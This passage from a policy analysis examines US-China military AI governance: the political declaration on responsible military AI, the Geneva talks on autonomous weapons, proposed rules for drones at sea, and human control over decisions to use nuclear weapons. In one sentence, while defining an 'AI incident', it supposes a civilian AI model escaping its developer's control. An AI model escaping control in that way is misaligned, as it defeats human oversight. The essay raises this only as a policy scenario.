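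States that endorse the declaration agree that they should review the legality of their military AI and have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, including weapons. They should train operators to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias. They should also give each system a well-defined purpose, test it throughout its life, and be able to shut it down if it behaves in unintended ways. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped that line.

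The declaration creates no legal obligations, and nobody inspects the endorsing states or penalizes them for ignoring it. Stokes counted 47 endorsing states in early 2024. By May 2026, the United States and 54 other states had endorsed it, which is slow growth given how little it requires of them. China had not endorsed it.

Stokes argued for this kind of work because military AI has no inherited rules, so states that act early can shape the rules. The declaration could also reduce risk without China, because a fault in an American system could start an accident between the two navies, and better American testing would make that less likely. It cannot prevent faults in Chinese systems, and even the reduction in American faults depends on whether the Pentagon carries out the testing.

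American interest in leading this effort has faded. Perry World House describes a rapid shift from multilateral leadership under Biden to a more isolationist approach under Trump. Stokes and Scharre (2025) make a similar criticism more mildly, writing that Washington needs to take the lead "again" if it wants to set the rules.

### Allies and the Geneva talks

Washington can work with allies militarily as well as diplomatically. In his testimony, Stokes pointed to NATO's AI strategy and to AUKUS, a partnership with Australia and the United Kingdom that includes joint work on advanced technology. Allies can add money, engineers and data, and they can stop China from buying elsewhere what it cannot buy from the United States. They can also refuse to cooperate, as their protests against the AI Diffusion Rule showed.

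The largest multilateral effort is in Geneva, where governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

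The experts will have to define what they are regulating. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Stokes called China's official position on regulating them ambiguous. Washington can take part in these talks without Beijing's permission, but the Geneva process works by consensus, so China can block a text it dislikes. Several of the five pathways also involve software that analyzes intelligence or advises commanders, which even a strong text on weapons might not cover.

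### Intelligence and net assessment

CNAS also wanted the government to prioritize intelligence on China's military AI and "net assessment," a systematic comparison of the two sides' strengths and weaknesses. Stokes warned that China's secrecy could lead to a strategic surprise if the PLA made an undetected breakthrough. He wanted analysts to track China's failures as well as its progress, and to learn what data China can get, such as records from Russian combat systems in Ukraine and Syria. Such data would ease one of the shortages that PLA experts complain about most.

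NSPM-11 takes up the first half of this advice. It directs the intelligence agencies to prioritize foreign AI, from chips to finished applications, and tells the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies. The second half is less secure, because in March 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was closing its Office of Net Assessment, which had made such comparisons since the 1970s, though it also said it would draw up a plan to rebuild the office.

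A net assessment has to count Chinese drones and also estimate how they would perform against American forces, which have their own software and faults. CSET considers a direct comparison of the two militaries' AI difficult even to attempt. But if Washington underrates the PLA, it may fail to deter an attack. Overrating the PLA may lead it to rush unsafe systems into service to catch up with a rival that is actually behind.

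### Would an American edge make war less likely?

CNAS worried that a Chinese edge in military AI could raise the risk of war. Chinese leaders can worry about an American edge for the same reason, and they may respond by building more nuclear weapons, putting their missiles on higher alert, or hurrying their own AI into service. This is the security dilemma Scharre describes, and a Hoover Institution essay calls the one between the United States and China severe and seemingly worsening. CNAS had seen the problem by 2017, when one of its reports recommended strengthening America's advantages while looking for ways to limit the danger to stability, according to a summary by the China Aerospace Studies Institute.

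Supporters of deterrence reply that a Chinese military edge would be more likely to lead to war than an American one. The most likely war between the two countries would begin with a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan by force. A Chinese edge would make that attempt more tempting and an American edge would make it less so, while Washington has no comparable ambition to seize Chinese territory. American restraint also might not slow the PLA, since China has its own reasons for wanting a modern military.

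This reply is convincing about a planned invasion but weaker about nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could be certain that the United States will never invade and still fear that it could destroy their nuclear forces during a fight over Taiwan. According to Stokes, Chinese experts worry that American drones and surveillance could provide new ways to do this. The promise of an "enduring" advantage may add to the danger, because a government that expects to fall further behind each year has a reason to fight sooner.

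Nobody knows how much fear of American AI has sped up China's nuclear buildup, because nobody has separated its effect from the effects of missile defenses or Beijing's wider ambitions.

Washington could put its money into defending Taiwan and hold back on hunting China's mobile missile launchers, and it would not need a treaty to do so. Better maintenance and cheap drones that can sink landing ships would make an invasion of Taiwan harder without putting China's nuclear missiles at risk. Software that tracks mobile launchers or cuts command networks would threaten those missiles directly.

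Beijing might not believe it, though, because a sensor network that finds landing ships may also help find missile submarines, and nobody outside the Pentagon can see which software the Pentagon has chosen not to write. The public text of NSPM-11 does not distinguish between these uses, although the order also provides for a classified annex. An American edge probably makes a deliberate attack on Taiwan less likely, but it also gives Chinese leaders more reason to fear for their nuclear forces once a crisis has begun.

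## Agreements with China on military AI and nuclear weapons

The other four recommendations in the 2023 CNAS report depend largely on China. CNAS wanted Washington to negotiate confidence-building measures on military AI, keep pursuing general ways to manage a crisis, make military AI a pillar of nuclear diplomacy, and reduce other dangers that AI's speed could worsen. Confidence-building measures, such as advance notice, exchanges of information and rules of conduct, make misunderstandings between rivals less likely and usually require less of governments than treaties do.

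AI's speed could worsen some dangers that already exist without it. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study by Tom Shugart, points out that in naval warfare with missiles, the side that attacks effectively first usually wins. China's missiles would also do the most damage if they caught American aircraft on the ground and ships in port. Faster decisions would add to the temptation to strike first, which both sides already have. Washington could reduce China's temptation without Beijing's consent by spreading American aircraft over more bases.

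### Three topics for early talks

In his 2024 testimony, Stokes suggested three early topics for talks with China but urged modest expectations. The two governments could work toward ranking military AI applications by risk, exchange selected information about how they test their systems, and discuss how to implement the principle that humans always stay "in the loop" for actions involving nuclear weapons.

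Both sides would probably put repair software near the bottom of a risk hierarchy and anything that could launch a nuclear weapon at the top. They would have more trouble agreeing on the uses in between. American officers may regard software that searches satellite images as routine, while Chinese officials might rank it among the most dangerous uses if it could find their mobile missile launchers. Even if they failed to agree on a ranking, each government would learn which of its programs most alarm the other.

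The United States and China could make accidents rarer by exchanging information about how they test military AI, and each navy has an interest in the other's drones working properly. But a military that describes its tests in detail may reveal where its systems fail, and good advice could help a rival build better weapons. Comparing general procedures, such as who must approve a system before a unit receives it, would be easier than comparing test results.

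### Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

Shugart recommended rules for how drones behave because he thought a ban on autonomous weapons had little chance of success. Some weapons already in service choose targets with little human help. In a war, each side would also try to jam the other's communications, so drones that could not act alone would be of little use.

He therefore looked for rules that the other side could check. The crew of a Chinese ship can see an American drone's position, speed, lights and markings, and perhaps whether it is armed. They can't readily tell whether a person is steering it, what it will do if attacked, or whether it carries a nuclear weapon.

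Shugart proposed three steps:

1. The United States, preferably with allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines, announces rules for its own drones and keeps the right to suspend them.
2. Washington and Beijing make small changes to their existing agreements on safe encounters at sea and in the air, through naval talks that already exist.
3. They negotiate a fuller agreement. It would set radio frequencies for contact between drones and crewed ships or aircraft, require safe flying, and forbid blinding a drone's navigation sensors or control links. It would also ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

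Either side could suspend any part of the fuller agreement except the ban on nuclear weapons. That exception makes sense given the stakes, but the only permanent rule would then be one that Shugart considers hard to verify.

He also recommended a signal to show that a drone's operators have lost control of it. If two autonomous ships collided, the signal could help show that the collision was accidental before either side had to explain it. A navy could send the signal falsely, so it would help most if the two sides had already used it honestly in minor incidents.

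Shugart assessed his options in a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. Such an exercise can reveal loopholes in the rules, but not how often real captains would obey them. He warns that one or both sides may set the rules aside in a full-blown crisis. Drones let leaders respond without risking their own people, which gives them a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation that they may not want to give up. He expects the rules to be more useful in ordinary times, when they could prevent the incident that would start a crisis.

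Better evidence comes from the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which set rules for how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other. Collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. That agreement covered ships whose captains could use a radio and risked dying in a bad collision. Because drones lack both safeguards, there is reason to write rules for them but to expect somewhat less from those rules.

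### Russia as a third nuclear power

The 2023 report covered the United States and China. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), which Stokes wrote with Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, also covers Russia. It argues that China's nuclear buildup has turned a two-sided nuclear order into a more volatile three-sided one, just as militaries are adopting AI.

The CNAS report divides the problem of military AI and nuclear weapons into three areas. AI could enter the command and communications systems for nuclear weapons. It could change the nuclear balance, for instance by making hidden missiles easier to find. It could also draw nuclear weapons into a conventional war, because conventional forces that use AI may threaten or share systems that nuclear forces need.

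In their view, the danger of a given use depends on the role of humans, whether the AI is a "single point of failure," and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The second factor is a useful addition to the usual debate about human control. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports a missile launch. If the system is one of four independent sources and the other three show nothing, officers have good reason to doubt the warning. If all four sources pass through the same AI before reaching a person, that person is still in charge but has no independent source to check the AI against.

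Kahl and his co-authors made eight recommendations. Several develop the 2023 proposal to link military AI with nuclear diplomacy, for example by including AI in talks on nuclear risks and nuclear weapons in talks on AI. They also recommended reviews of AI in the American arsenal, and policy and technical criteria for how and when to keep humans involved in every nuclear-related process. They wanted AI-enabled defenses for satellites and networks so that an enemy would gain less by attacking them. Allies would also need a say because they rely on American nuclear protection.

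Russia makes agreements between the United States and China harder to reach. If Washington builds sensors to find Russia's mobile missiles, China has to assume that those sensors could also find its own. A promise to Beijing not to look for Chinese launchers would then be less reassuring, and Washington would be reluctant to give up the sensors while Russia kept its missiles. The authors also point to growing coordination between Beijing and Moscow. Still, a rule that a human must decide on nuclear use could probably be extended to Russia more easily than a limit on sensors or warheads, because it does not require the three arsenals to be equal.

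### What the leaders agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. A year later, they agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler attribute the second agreement to "a year of grinding diplomacy." China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, but nothing followed in the next six months.

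Stokes and Remler published their article shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. They wanted him to reaffirm the nuclear commitment, have experts work out what it means in practice, and extend the talks to conventional weapons. The two militaries could discuss what happens when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target or when autonomous ships collide. Stokes and Remler called military AI the most tractable AI issue between the two countries because both want to avoid unintended escalation, whereas they compete commercially and distrust each other on the misuse of AI.

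Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* China's Commerce Ministry said the first round took place in September as part of economic and trade consultations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can discuss AI safety but have no authority over drones or missiles.

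During Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on AI's "risks and benefits" and does not mention military AI. After the eight main items, it separately lists a planned memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication.

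The incident channel may therefore not cover military AI. Neither government has publicly defined an "AI incident." A civilian model that escapes its developer's control would presumably count. A navy drone that rams a ship might also count, or it might fall under the military memorandum. During a collision, officials would lose time deciding which channel to use, and the people on the AI channel might not know what the navy's software had done.

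Neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place or that the militaries have signed the memorandum. In *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents*, a mid-November article in the Russian magazine *Profile*, Tserkovny (2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing the talks. This account is secondhand, but it suggests that Beijing is not always the side causing the delay.

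### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions," and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

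The first commitment would cover a ship's automatic missile defenses and conflict with the Pentagon's own rules, which allow autonomous weapons. The second would affect neither. It would allow a general to approve an attack by 500 drones that then choose every target themselves.

Beijing does not appear to have confirmed either version. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi said the two countries should work together on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control." That is compatible with Bessent's account, but it does not mention military decisions, and Xinhua attributed it to Xi rather than reporting it as an agreement between the two leaders. China may have accepted the understanding in private, or Bessent may have given a general remark a more specific meaning.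 Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

The two governments do not even use the same term for the technology. After the September visit, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent used the abbreviation "SI," but the Chinese foreign ministry and Xinhua kept writing "AI" in English. The choice of term would matter in a formal agreement, because a lawyer could argue that ordinary targeting software is not superintelligent.

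China and the United States also use "strategic stability" to describe their whole relationship, not just the nuclear balance. In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) based this relationship on "fairness and reciprocity," while China's September list put "respect" first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that the two countries define the term differently. Their shared use of the phrase is therefore poor evidence that they have agreed on anything about nuclear weapons.

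### Do talks reward Beijing?

Critics say diplomacy encourages Washington to accommodate China, and there is some support for this. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* judges that Beijing's emphasis on stability in May seemed intended to extend the trade truce and win China more time and "strategic space." Shugart also found that China tends to treat military communication as a reward for American behavior it likes. China has often rebuffed American attempts to restore contact, and the two countries' military leaders went more than a year without speaking before December 2023.

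Stokes and Remler reply that diplomacy can strengthen deterrence because it lets Washington explain how it would respond to particular actions. They add that if China walks out of talks, other countries will blame China. The first argument is better. A clear warning can prevent a miscalculation, but a government that fears for its nuclear deterrent will probably not change its policy to look cooperative.

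The talks are better judged by what Washington gives up for them. It does not seem to have loosened chip controls, since the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The critics would have a stronger case if Washington delayed export controls or arms sales to Taiwan to keep a dialogue going. China's habit of treating contact as a reward is also a danger, because a crisis channel that Beijing closes whenever relations worsen will be closed when it is most needed.

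Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining an advantage, particularly after it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also correctly expected more American controls whatever happened in the talks. A more hopeful analysis from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising."

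### China's record on commitments

Stokes and Remler concede that China has a poor record on earlier bilateral commitments, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. Chinese warships have repeatedly come dangerously close to American ships, despite international collision rules and an agreement with Washington meant to prevent this. China and India had several agreements to keep their border calm, yet their troops fought deadly clashes there from 2020.

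The border case also shows why an imperfect agreement can be worth having. Shugart notes that limits on weapons led the troops to fight with fists and clubs instead of guns, which may have kept the death toll down. But trust between India and China has continued to decline, and some Indians now consider the agreements nearly meaningless. Breaking an agreement can also make a crisis worse if the other side sees it as a reason to retaliate.

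Skeptics add that any agreement would constrain the United States more than China because only the United States would keep its promises. Stokes and Remler answer that American diplomats can promote standards that the Pentagon already follows. Such an agreement would put the United States at little disadvantage even if China cheated. But because the Pentagon would change little, most of the benefit would have to come from changes in the PLA's behavior.

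The harm from a breach depends on which rule is broken. If a Chinese drone ignores an agreed radio frequency, the American ship's crew knows at once and can keep its distance. If China secretly let an AI system launch nuclear weapons, the United States might not find out until it was too late. So rules for encounters at sea are a better place to start with an untrustworthy partner, even though nuclear weapons are far more dangerous.

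### What human control means and who could check it

The 2024 understanding covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Its wording would still allow AI to detect the supposed attack, estimate how many missiles are coming, and recommend a response, leaving a leader a few minutes to approve it. Because of automation bias, the leader might defer to the recommendation, in which case the machine would effectively have made the decision.

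A more useful commitment would cover the earlier steps too. The two governments could agree, for example, that people will check any warning of an attack against a source that does not rely on the same AI, and that a leader can always see how uncertain the system is. They could also require a person to approve each change to the software that handles nuclear orders. Stokes and Remler wanted experts to discuss details like these, and *Averting AI Armageddon* recommended settling them at home as criteria.

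None of this would make the commitment verifiable. Inspectors would need access to either country's most secret software, and engineers could change it after the inspectors left.

China's attitude makes inspections still less likely. Shugart, drawing on research by the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao, explains that Chinese officials tend to think inspections favor the stronger side. Some Chinese experts believe that the United States misused arms control inspections to look inside Soviet society. American officials usually see verification as a way to build trust, while China tends to want trust first. China also prefers multilateral inspections to bilateral ones. It has some reason for concern, because a country with a smaller nuclear force depends more on hiding it, and an inspector who learns how China's command system works also learns how to attack it.

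Supporters of the nuclear commitment can reply that both governments have their own reasons to keep it. No president wants software to start a nuclear war, and the Communist Party insists on tight political control of nuclear weapons. Both sides are therefore unlikely to cheat on the final decision, but for the same reason the promise may not change much. It is mainly useful as a starting point for talks on the steps before that decision, where each military is more tempted to rely on AI.

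Self-interest is much less reassuring for conventional weapons. If a drone lost its radio link in a war over Taiwan, it could either stop fighting or act alone, and both militaries would have a strong reason to choose the second. If they had promised to keep humans involved in every military decision, they would probably break that promise within a day of jamming starting. They would have more reason to keep a narrower promise to require named leaders to approve any attack on early-warning satellites or nuclear command networks, because breaking it could bring a nuclear response.
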